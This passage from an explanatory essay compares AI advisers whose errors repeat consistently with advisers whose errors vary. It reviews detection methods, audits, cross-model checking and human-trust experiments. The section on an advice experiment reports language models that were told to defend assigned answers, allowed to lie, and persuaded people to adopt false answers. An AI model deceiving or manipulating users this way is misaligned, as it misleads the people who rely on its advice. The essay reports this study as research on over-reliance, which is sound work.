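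Their method also wouldn't catch Adviser B's errors. B always gives the same answer to the same wording, so ten samples would have zero entropy even when the answer is wrong. The clinic would have to reword the question each time, which Farquhar and colleagues suggest as an extension. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gives a practical reason to do this. On multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1-mini picked option D too rarely regardless of its content, and shuffling the options lowered the model's accuracy. Some of its apparent certainty therefore came from the order of the options, which repeated sampling doesn't change.

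### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this kind of detector misses. They took a model's answer at temperature 0, then sampled 15 more at 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and all 15 others meant the same thing, they called it a self-consistent error. This differs from a stable error as defined here, because they used only one wording of each question, and another wording might have produced a different answer. But every stable error that also persists across resampling is a self-consistent error.

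Among nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors on science and trivia questions. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly with model size, so they made up a growing share of all errors.

To compare detectors fairly, Tan and colleagues built two test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers, one containing only inconsistent errors and the other only self-consistent ones. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether an answer is right. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions.

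| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's verdict on its own answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe combined with a second model's | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Across four models and both sets of questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. Low scores were almost inevitable because the researchers selected errors on which all the samples agreed. The entropy of those errors was bound to be close to zero, while some right answers came with a little disagreement. The other methods don't depend on agreement, so it is more informative that they also did worse. Even with the probe, self-consistent errors were harder to distinguish from right answers, which suggests that the model's internal activations contain less evidence of these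 errors.

The remedy in the last row is to give the answer to a second model, train another probe on that model's activations and take a weighted average of the two probes' scores. This helped in every combination of model and question set when both probes were trained on questions similar to those in the test. A larger second model from a different family worked best. But the developer needs answers already marked right or wrong to train the probes, and on unfamiliar questions the scores were less accurate to begin with.

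Other studies confirm that unanimous samples can be wrong, though how often varies a lot. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that among answers models gave with at least 95% probability, agreement between samples barely distinguished right from wrong, with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.54. In the study of self-reported confidence, three further samples all supported four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet's eight. The counts are small, but for most of the errors, at least one of the three samples disagreed. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on Apple devices and whose stated confidence averaged about 99%. Agreement among five samples predicted its errors better than any signal from a single answer. Sampling is therefore still worth doing, but agreement does not prove that an answer is right.

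Reasoning may make agreement among samples less useful for detecting the errors that remain. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. With reasoning on, this probability rose in all ten comparisons, for example from 30% to 49% for the 32-billion-parameter model on one set of mathematics problems. Reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning made errors more scattered, but they compared long attempts with shorter ones, whereas Althoubi compared reasoning with none.

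A similar problem arises with chest X-rays, for which *Consistent but Dangerous* used a different kind of entropy, calculated from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in a single answer. On the PadChest questions, average entropy was lower in "Dangerous" cases, where the model gave the same answer across wordings and even without the X-ray, than in "Fragile" cases, where it used the X-ray but changed its answer with the wording. A hospital that sent only high-entropy answers to a radiologist would tend to review the "Fragile" cases and leave the "Dangerous" ones unreviewed.

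This isn't necessarily a failure to detect errors. In the version of MedGemma with targeted training, 99.6% of the "Dangerous" answers were right, compared with 0.4% of the "Fragile" ones, partly because the wording of those questions gave away the answer. Screening by entropy would have removed mostly wrong answers. But it couldn't have revealed that the right answers didn't depend on the patient's X-ray, which would matter at a hospital whose questions contained no such hints.

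### Audits with and without known answers

Confidence scores apply to one answer at a time. An audit can try many cases and wordings before any patient relies on the adviser. Suppose the auditor doesn't know the right answers but tries k wordings of a case with two possible answers, and each wording independently has a probability p of getting the right one. The auditor will see a disagreement unless all the answers are right or all are wrong:

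P(disagreement) = 1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the adviser gets a case right 80% of the time, an auditor who tries three wordings has a 48% chance of seeing the answers disagree (1 − 0.8³ − 0.2³). If the adviser gives the same wrong answer every time, that chance is zero however many wordings the auditor tries.

An auditor with an answer key can detect a stable error by asking the question once. If the error is unstable and the model answers correctly for 80% of wordings, a single test will detect it only 20% of the time.

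| Wordings tried | Unstable case, no key | Unstable case, with key | Stable error, no key | Stable error, with key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 48% | 49% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 67% | 67% | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 89% | 0% | 100% |

An auditor who tries a few wordings of a question can detect inconsistent answers almost as well without an answer key as with one, but needs the key to know which answer is right. The auditor also needs the key to detect an error that the model repeats under every wording.

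If the clinic's staff have no answer key and try three of the ten wordings for every case type, they will find none of adviser A's 16 faulty case types and about 27 of adviser B's 50. That is slightly more than 48% because they never repeat a wording. With a key and only one wording per case type, they will find all 16 of A's and on average 10 of B's. So stable errors are easier to detect than erratic ones only when staff have a key.

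A clinic can't test every kind of case, so it has to take a sample. If a stable error affects 1% of cases, the chance that a random sample of n cases includes none of them is 0.99ⁿ. The clinic therefore needs 299 cases with known answers to have a 95% chance of finding the error. If the adviser instead gives a wrong answer to only a fifth of the wordings in that 1% of cases, and the clinic tries one wording per case, it needs 1,497 cases.

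That comparison favours stable errors partly because they produce wrong answers more often. At the same overall error rate, a single test on a random case has the same chance of finding either kind. But if an adviser passes all 299 tests, the clinic can be fairly sure that stable errors affect no more than about 1% of cases, while errors that appear under one wording in five could still affect almost 5%.

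The answer key also has to be very accurate. If 1% of its answers are wrong, an audit for an error that affects 1% of cases will produce about as many false alarms as real findings. A random sample of 299 patients will probably include nobody with a condition that affects one in 10,000, so the clinic would have to add such cases deliberately.

An auditor who doesn't know the right answer may still know that two answers must differ. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Decisive edits work the same way. If a doctor is sure that a sudden onset should change the advice, an adviser that gives the same advice before and after that edit has made at least one mistake. Such tests could expose many of Adviser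 A's faults, since it failed 15 of its 25 decisive edits.

But this method also misses the error when a model rejects the true claim and accepts the false one, because the model hasn't contradicted itself. Gorbett and colleagues point out that a model trained to answer such pairs consistently will rarely contradict itself, so the test will find few of its errors even if it makes many. A developer who uses consistency training may therefore need an answer key more than a developer who doesn't.

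### Finding an error and repairing it

Stable errors are easier to diagnose and fix once someone has found them. An engineer can run the case again, see the same mistake, and check whether it comes from an outdated guideline, a faulty instruction or the model itself. After a repair, one run shows whether the same wording now gets the right answer. The repair also helps everyone who would have received the same bad advice.

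It is harder to confirm that an erratic error has been fixed. An adviser that failed on 20% of wordings before the repair already had an 80% chance of passing any single test. The engineer needs 14 passes in a row, each with a new wording, before the chance that an unimproved adviser would pass them all falls below 5%. The engineer can at least reproduce Adviser B's failures from a record of the exact question, because its answer to a given wording never changes. If a system samples its answers at random, repeating the same question may not reproduce the error.

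But reproducing a mistake doesn't explain it. Tan and colleagues say that the causes of self-consistent errors still need investigation, and Yona and colleagues argue that developers can fix a model's confident factual errors only by giving it more knowledge. A developer might also fix the answer to one wording of the headache question without fixing the underlying fault. A proper retest would include new paraphrases of the case, changes to its decisive details, and cases the adviser used to get right.

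Developers can sometimes reduce erratic errors without knowing any of the right answers, by taking a majority vote among the system's samples or having it decline to answer when they disagree. Neither method helps with stable errors. An erratic error may therefore be easier to contain when nobody has identified it, although a stable error is easier to repair once someone has found it.

### Checking one model with another

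Doctors' time is expensive, so a clinic might ask a second model to check the first one's answers. This helps with stable errors only if the second model doesn't make the same ones. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that each model accepts a false claim, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues give the probability that both accept it:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

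If two models each accept 10% of false claims, the second catches 90% of the first one's mistakes when their errors are independent, but only about two-thirds when their errors have a correlation of 0.25.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims from five datasets. After adjusting for the models' tendency to answer yes, they found that both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims. The rate would have been 9.3% if the models' errors were independent, so correlation added 4 points. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair accepted were false. That share should be lower for an adviser that is usually right, because half the claims in the tests were false.

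Choosing models from different families helped little. When the researchers used probes instead of the models' written answers, errors were less correlated in these pairs than in same-family pairs (0.26 compared with 0.36 for one type of probe). But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Most of the shared error came from ordinary inaccuracy, so a more accurate checker generally helped more than one from a different family. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that larger second models were the most useful.

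The evidence is mixed on how much models from different developers share errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer made more similar mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models that judge other models' answers, found about as much correlation between models from different providers as between models from the same provider. Even a different kind of model may not catch the errors, since in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), ordinary language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a model built for making decisions.

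More encouragingly, Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, the much larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. This is compatible with the 60% overlap that Kim and colleagues found, because their figure counts only questions both models got wrong, and Llama probably answered many of the questions Qwen got wrong correctly. A clinic that already uses one of the best models can't check it with a much stronger one, so it shouldn't expect a figure as low as 9.6%.

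Adding more models soon stops helping. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and were wrong on 29 of them. Unanimous errors would have been extremely rare among nine independent judges of the same accuracy.

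The answer key in that test was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagreed, so some of the 29 may be defensible readings. Medical and legal questions can be ambiguous too. But a clinic that accepted every unanimous answer could not tell a defensible reading from a shared mistake unless it checked some of those answers against a source other than the models.

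## Which kind of error costs more user trust?

When confidence scores and audits miss an error, the patient has to decide whether to believe the advice. If she asks Adviser B about her headache in two ways and gets different answers, she knows one is wrong and may stop using B. If she asks Adviser A and gets the same wrong answer twice, she has no reason to stop. An erratic adviser could therefore lose more trust than a consistently wrong one, even if it is right more often. The experiments that compare these two kinds of error most directly predate chatbots and involve people supervising machinery.

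### A faulty pump

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, had people run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. The operators could control a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and they rated how much they trusted it. Lee (2020) repeated the experiment for a doctoral thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, which also describes the original design and results. The pump could have a control fault, moving more or less milk than the operator requested, or a display fault, showing the wrong flow rate. Either fault could be constant (wrong in the same way every time) or variable (wrong by a random amount).

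For both control and display, trust was highest when the pump was accurate, lower with a constant fault and lowest with a variable one. Trust grew from one run to the next when the pump was accurate or had a constant fault, but not when the fault was variable. The study had only six operators, all male engineering students.

Muir and Moray also found that any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even one that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Operators who trusted the automation more used it more and monitored it less.

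Lee and See (2004), in the research review *Trust in automation*, cite this work and a later study by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) for the claim that a small, unpredictable fault reduced trust more than a large, constant one. Their explanation is that operators can learn to compensate for a systematic fault but not for a random one. If a pump always moves 10% too much milk, for example, the operator can ask for 9% less and get the right amount. They support this with evidence that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, and that trust in a machine with a lasting fault declines only until its operators understand the fault and learn to work around it.

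How often a machine fails also affects trust. Lee and See cite an estimate from the 2000 study that trust falls steeply once reliability drops below 90%, but other studies put the threshold at 70% or 60%, so it seems to depend on the system.

### What later experiments tested

Several researchers have since rebuilt the simulated plant. Their best-known negative result concerns a different claim, about how trust develops. Muir and Moray found that an operator's overall trust depended at first on faith that the pump would cope with future situations, then on its dependability, and finally on how predictable it was from moment to moment. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, found instead that dependability was the best predictor throughout. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, found in two experiments that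 dependability mattered first, and predictability and faith later. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the 2021 study as a failed replication in its entry on *Trust in automation. Part II*. But operators could build trust in any of these orders and still lose more of it to a variable fault than to a constant one.

Jieun Lee's thesis did test the faults again, in two experiments with 12 students each. Some students let the simulated plant crash, which left nine in the first analysis and ten in the second. The constant fault was 10%, and the variable fault was random with a standard deviation of 2%. Measured by mean squared error, the constant fault was therefore 25 times as large (10² compared with 2²). Averaging the thesis's trust ratings, which run from 0 to 100, gives these results:

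| | No fault | Constant fault | Variable fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display, first experiment | 83.0 | 79.0 | 74.9 |
| Display, second experiment | 83.6 | 80.0 | 74.7 |
| Control, first experiment | 80.3 | 76.3 | 80.3 |
| Control, second experiment | 81.4 | 75.7 | 81.3 |

With display faults, as in the original study, the much smaller variable fault reduced trust more than the constant one. With control faults, the constant fault reduced trust more and the variable fault had almost no effect, perhaps because the constant fault also lowered the operators' scores. Only the display faults had a statistically significant effect on overall trust, and the clear difference was between a variable fault and no fault. In the second experiment, however, students also rated the pump's control and its display separately, and both ratings were significantly lower with a variable display fault than with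 a constant one.

Jieun Lee concludes that the type of failure had a relatively small effect on trust. That conclusion is reasonable for the control faults, but for the display faults the thesis gives some support to the original claim. The display may also be the better comparison for a chatbot, because both supply information that a person must act on.

The thesis is only a weak test of Lee and See's explanation. Most of the students didn't notice the faults, and those who did couldn't say exactly what was wrong, so they couldn't have developed a strategy. Trust did rise slightly over four runs with a variable control fault (from about 77 to 80), which counts against the explanation, whereas Muir and Moray found no such increase. The thesis didn't test the link between trust and monitoring, because it didn't measure how closely students monitored the pump. It also shares some of its work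 with Long and colleagues, so the two sets of results aren't independent.

All these samples are tiny. They make it plausible that unpredictable information reduces trust more than information with a constant error, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much more.

### Mistakes that people can see

A patient might consult a chatbot only a few times, so each visible mistake could matter a lot. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people tried to recognise images they had seen earlier, using an automated aid over 40 trials. The aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. If the same is true of advice, an erratic adviser would need several right answers to make up for one obvious mistake.

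Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how errors affect people's willingness to use a generative AI tool. They showed 577 American adults ten of the tool's attempts to draw diagrams. Depending on the group, one, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. A random price decided whether each bid succeeded, and successful bidders paid that price instead of their bid, so people had a reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

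The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more, because such errors make a tool seem less predictable, but the difference in bids was only about a cent and could have been chance. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read about AI seemed to mind easy errors more. After seeing five of them, they bid about 9 cents less than other participants who saw the same errors.

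Both groups saw a pattern they could learn, since the tool failed on either simple diagrams or complex ones, so this result doesn't show that people tolerate inconsistency. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people care how clearly they can see where a tool will fail, and they expect errors with no obvious pattern to reduce reliance more than errors in surprising places. That prediction fits Lee and See's explanation, but the experiment didn't test it.

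People may also lose trust when somebody catches and corrects a mistake. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students choosing courses with a human adviser. In half of the versions, the adviser at first missed that a course was invalid. The adviser then found the mistake by checking a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check, or received an automatic warning from the assistant. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

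The students still had less trust in an adviser who had made a mistake, and were less willing to use that adviser again. They rated the adviser lower on expertise, integrity and benevolence. Catching the mistake didn't significantly increase trust in the AI assistant, and the assistant's involvement didn't significantly reduce the damage to trust in the adviser. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues note that the assistant was always right, so the study doesn't show how people react when the AI errs.

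The students could not check the schedule themselves. If nobody had caught the mistake, their experience would have looked the same as that of students whose adviser made none, and they presumably would have trusted the adviser just as much. The study didn't test this, but a patient who keeps getting the same wrong advice is in the same position. The patient might trust a clinic less if it caught the error and told them than if it never noticed.

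None of these experiments showed people a chatbot that contradicted itself, so they are only indirect evidence about how people respond to an inconsistent adviser. Contradictions reduce trust only when people notice them by repeating a question or comparing answers, and many go unseen. For example, the two participants in Bean and colleagues' study who got opposite advice about a terrible headache each saw only one answer.

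### When losing trust is useful

A drop in trust does harm only if the advice deserved the trust. Lee and See define overtrust as trusting a system more than its abilities justify, and distrust as trusting it less. Both can do harm. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

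By that standard, a contradiction can help the person who sees it. Suppose 100 patients, one for each case type, each ask Adviser B their question in two of the ten wordings, picked at random. On average, about 81 get two right answers, 18 get one right and one wrong, and one gets two wrong. If the 18 who see a contradiction call a nurse who gives them the right answer, only about one patient in 100 acts on bad advice. If they instead rely on their own judgement, which is right 60% of the time, about eight patients act on bad advice, still fewer than the ten who would if everyone asked B once and followed its answer.

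With Adviser A, 16 patients get the same wrong answer both times, without a warning. They may even feel more confident, because people often treat agreement as confirmation. Users could rate A above B in a satisfaction survey partly because A's users never see the evidence against it.

Untested trust can also make people less careful. According to Parasuraman and Riley, how well people monitor automation depends partly on its reliability and consistency, and on the operator's workload. Lee and See describe experiments in which people with several tasks missed failures in highly reliable automation, while people whose only task was to watch it caught almost all of them. Experienced pilots did no better when they had other work to do. A busy doctor using Adviser A would be in a similar situation, with many correct answers and no contradictions to prompt a check.

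Lee and See mention Moray's argument that checking less can be optimal, because checking takes time and a reliable system seldom fails. A doctor who double-checked every answer from an adviser that was right 99.9% of the time would probably neglect something more important. But this argument applies only if the doctor has a realistic idea of the failure rate, which a run of consistent answers doesn't provide.

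The advantage of a constant fault in the pump experiments also doesn't carry over easily to advice. A pump operator can correct a constant fault the same way every time, but most of Adviser A's answers are right, so reversing them all would make most of them wrong. Its users would need to know which 16 case types to distrust, and whether they could learn this depends on whether they find out how the advice turned out.

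### When people give up on the better adviser

A defender of consistency can reply that people who lose trust in a system may abandon it for something worse rather than check its answers more carefully. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this *algorithm aversion* in 2015. As Anthis and colleagues summarise the research, people stop using fairly simple algorithms after seeing even minor mistakes, and they judge an algorithm more harshly than a human adviser who errs. In other studies, people preferred an algorithm to human judgement or followed it when they shouldn't have, so algorithm aversion is not universal.

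The bids in the diagram experiment are consistent with some underuse. If a tool succeeds nine times in ten, the chance to win 50 cents is worth 45 cents on average, but people who had seen that success rate bid only 27. People who had seen a success rate of five in ten bid 21 cents for a chance worth 25, so the better tool was undervalued by more. People may have had good reasons to bid low, since they had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have doubted their ability to do so, and some people dislike any gamble. Because every group saw at least one error, the experiment can't show how much the first error reduces trust.

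Suppose a patient sees B contradict itself and from then on uses only her own judgement, which is again right 60% of the time. She will get about 40 of her next 100 questions wrong, compared with 10 if she had simply followed B and 16 if she had followed A. If more than a fifth of B's users abandoned it like this while all of A's users stayed, A's users would get more right answers on average, even though A is less accurate. If the users who stayed with B asked every question twice and took each contradiction to the nurse, that threshold would rise to about 38%.

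A fifth of users could plausibly give up. Someone who asked B about ten types of case, in two wordings each, would have an 86% chance of seeing at least one contradiction. Giving up can also be hard to reverse. Lee and See point out that people who don't use a system get little new information about it, so their trust has no chance to recover. In the experiments they review, trust didn't fully recover even after the automation became more reliable, possibly because operators had switched to manual control and could no longer see how it performed.

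The loss of trust therefore depends largely on whether a contradiction makes a patient distrust one answer or the whole system. Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component. A patient probably sees a chatbot as a single component. If it contradicts itself about her headache, she may also stop believing what it tells her about her blood pressure tablets, even if that advice is correct however she words the question.

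Expectations also seem to matter. Lee and See report that people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it when they find that it isn't. They also describe a study in which pilots used a display that predicted the movements of other aircraft but was only partly reliable. Knowing this helped the pilots trust the display about the right amount and divide their attention sensibly between its predictions and the raw data. Similarly, a patient who knows beforehand that B's answers can change with the wording might respond to a contradiction by calling a nurse about that question and keep using B for others.

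## Can people learn when to overrule the adviser?

The best argument for Adviser A is that it is wrong on the same case types every time. A nurse who knew its 16 faulty case types could ignore its advice on those and follow it on the other 84, and none of its errors would reach a patient. Knowing which case types Adviser B can get wrong is less useful. There are 50 of them, but B is right about those 80% of the time, so a nurse who ignored its advice on all 50 would lose 40 right answers to avoid 10 wrong ones.

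A system's *error boundary* separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Someone who knows this boundary can follow advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which is called *appropriate reliance*. Two sets of experiments have tested whether people can learn to do this from experience. In one, players of a simple game mostly learned to overrule an AI where it failed. In the other, students kept following a chatbot that had been wrong four times out of four, unless they were shown the right answers.

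### The Marvin game

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had people inspect objects on a simulated assembly line. For each object, an AI called Marvin recommended a verdict, "defective" or "not defective". The player could accept the verdict or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer. Accepting a right verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. Bansal and colleagues made the penalty large to imitate high-stakes decisions. With these payoffs, accepting earns more on average than pressing the button only when Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right.

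The game assigned the right verdicts at random, so players couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves. They could only learn where Marvin failed. For example, it might be wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. After every round, the game paid or charged players for their choice and gave them *ground-truth feedback*, which means they learned soon after a decision whether the advice was correct.

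The researchers hired 25 online workers for each version of the game and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. Some of those people may have tried and failed to find the pattern, so the results probably overstate how well the average player did.

The remaining players came closer to the best possible score as the game went on. One worker, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds, before she worked out that colour didn't matter.

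Players scored higher when a single combination of features described Marvin's errors, such as "red and square", than when it took two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". Scores also generally fell when the objects had more visible features, which gave players more possible patterns to consider.

Bansal and colleagues then made the errors less regular. In three versions, Marvin was always right outside its error region and was wrong about 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects inside it. Randomness made learning harder, but the share of players who made the best choice rose towards 100% in all three. In a fourth version, where Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects inside the region and 15% of those outside it, that share stayed close to half.

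The payoffs may explain part of that failure. When Marvin is wrong about 15% of the objects outside the region, accepting its advice there earns an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when it is always right. Players who pressed the button every time therefore lost little and had less reason to look for a pattern. But the lower payoff is itself a real effect of erratic errors, because occasional mistakes where advice is usually right make it less valuable even to someone who knows exactly where most of the mistakes are.

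### Advisers A and B at Marvin's prices

The same prices show how much a user would have to learn before A became the better choice. Suppose that following a right answer earns the clinic 4 cents, following a wrong one costs it 16 cents, and passing the question to a nurse who is always right earns nothing. Over 100 questions, one for each case type, the clinic would earn these amounts on average:

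| What the user does | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every answer | 80 cents | 200 cents |
| Overrules every case type the adviser can get wrong | 336 cents | 200 cents |
| Asks in two wordings and overrules contradictions | 80 cents | 307 cents |

A user who knows nothing about either adviser's errors does better with B, while one who knows both error boundaries perfectly does better with A. A's user saves 16 cents for each faulty case type she learns to overrule, so she has to learn eight of the 16 to do better than someone who simply follows B. If B's user asks every question twice, A's user has to learn 15.

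Even with perfect feedback, learning which case types A gets wrong takes a while. If questions come evenly from all 100 types and A's user remembers each faulty type after one bad experience, she will need about 66 questions on average to learn eight of the faulty types and 238 to learn 15. She could learn a simple pattern much faster. If A failed only when symptoms began suddenly, for instance, she might work that out after a few mistakes and overrule it on types she had never seen it get wrong.

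The comparison favors B in one way, because it assumes that asking a second question takes no time or effort and that its wording is chosen at random from the ten, whereas people tend to keep to one writing style.

### When an update moves the errors

A user's knowledge of an error boundary holds only until the developer changes the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of such a change using the Marvin game. Players worked through 150 objects, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through.

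For some players, the update only removed errors. If Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, for example, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. These players scored higher than people whose Marvin never changed. For other players, the update also introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. They scored lower than people who kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn when Marvin was wrong. Their performance eventually stabilized again, so part of the loss was temporary.

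The effect can be large with Marvin's payoffs. Suppose a nurse has learned all 16 of A's faulty case types and earns 336 cents per 100 questions. The developer then releases a version that is wrong about ten case types, all of them ones on which she trusts A. She now accepts 74 right answers and ten wrong ones, and overrules the other 16, which are now right. Her earnings fall to 136 cents, although the adviser's accuracy has risen from 84% to 90%. If the ten errors had all been among the original 16, she would still have earned 336 cents.

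Bansal and colleagues also measured how often ordinary retraining causes errors on cases a model used to get right. They trained classifiers to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later versions were more accurate overall, but they correctly predicted only 40% to 76% of the cases that the earlier versions had predicted correctly, depending on the task and the type of classifier. Few products make such a large jump from such a weak start, so these figures may overstate the problem for a mature system.

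The proposed remedy is to penalise new errors more than old ones during training:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × ordinary loss on cases the old version got right

With a moderate weight, λ, the new version kept more of the old version's right answers and lost little accuracy, but a higher weight made it less accurate. The researchers also tried rewarding the new version for imitating the old one, which encourages it to copy the old version's mistakes too.

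### An adviser that is wrong every time

Marvin's players learned the outcome of each decision, but people who consult a chatbot often don't. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this feedback matters in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those again.

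In most conditions the adviser was a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. Its first four conversations gave it a track record, because it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. This table shows how often participants who talked to a language model switched to its answer in that last conversation:

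| Experiment | Right in all four | Right in half | Wrong in all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, with feedback | 90% | 55% | not tested |

In the first two experiments, the last question was one the participant felt unsure about, which helps to explain the high figures. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% of such participants would have switched by chance. The third experiment used the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Only about 3% would have switched by chance, and anyone who switched was accepting a false answer.

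When participants received feedback in the third experiment, 21% of those who had seen the adviser fail four times followed it on the last question, compared with 67% of those who had seen it succeed four times. Without feedback, the adviser's record had no detectable effect, although the researchers had expected participants to notice indirect signs of unreliability.

The results show that people failed to tell the two advisers apart, not that they preferred the one that was always wrong. The gap between the last two figures, 48% and 38%, amounts to about five people, because the two groups had only 97 participants between them, and a gap that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.35). The second experiment found almost no difference (89% and 90%). When the third experiment replaced the conversation with a one-line hint, the always-wrong adviser did slightly worse without feedback (16%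 compared with 19%).

Some participants had noticed that something was wrong. When the adviser disagreed with them during the first four conversations of the third experiment, participants without feedback adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But resisting the false answers didn't make them more sceptical later. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

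Even with feedback, participants learned only part of what a user of Adviser A needs. The 67% who followed the previously reliable adviser in the third experiment made a mistake by doing so. They had learned from its four successes that it was generally good, but they had no way to know that the fifth question was different. Unlike Marvin's players, they had not learned when to trust the adviser, only how much to trust it overall.

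A perfect record also helped the language model more than it helped a human adviser. In the fourth experiment, some participants talked to another participant instead of a model. A perfect record raised the model's success rate from 55% to 90%. It raised a human adviser's only from 45% to 51%, an increase that could be due to chance. Overall, participants ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with a human adviser 65%. Trust in the model was already high in the first conversation and fell mainly when people learned of its errors.

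These experiments are a poor guide to how often patients would follow bad advice. The participants in the first three were psychology students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. Nobody earned anything for a right answer, and each person had only five short conversations in a single session. The fourth experiment recruited older adults online but always gave feedback, so only the student experiments support the finding that people need feedback. The adviser was also told to persuade, and an ordinary chatbot may argue less skilfully for its mistakes.

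However, the always-wrong adviser should have been easier to spot than Adviser A, which is wrong about one case type in six. If students couldn't detect four failures out of four without help, a patient is unlikely to notice A's occasional failures.

### What makes a predictable error useful

The differences between the tasks reconcile the two sets of results. Marvin's errors followed a short rule based on colours and shapes that players could see, and players got feedback every round. Predictable errors are useful to the person receiving advice only if their pattern is simple enough to learn, the person can see the features that define it, and feedback reveals the errors.

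*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) offers evidence that simplicity matters. The researchers paired experienced players of the strategy game StarCraft 2 with an AI helper that was useful in some situations and harmful in others. The players could decide when to use it, so they had a strong reason to learn its weaknesses. But the researchers found no evidence that experience alone significantly improved the players' understanding of the helper or their results. Both improved after the players reviewed replays with explanations of what the AI had done and its predictions of how well it would perform. Many players had begun with badly mistaken ideas about the helper, possibly because they were used to the AI opponents in commercial games.

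A simple error region can still be invisible to the user. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues point out that a doctor and an AI system may have different information about a patient. The doctor may know that the patient has stopped taking her tablets, while the system may have trends from thousands of readings. If the system's errors depend on something only it can detect, two patients will look identical to the doctor, but the advice will be right for one and wrong for the other. Errors that look regular to the developer will then seem random to the doctor.

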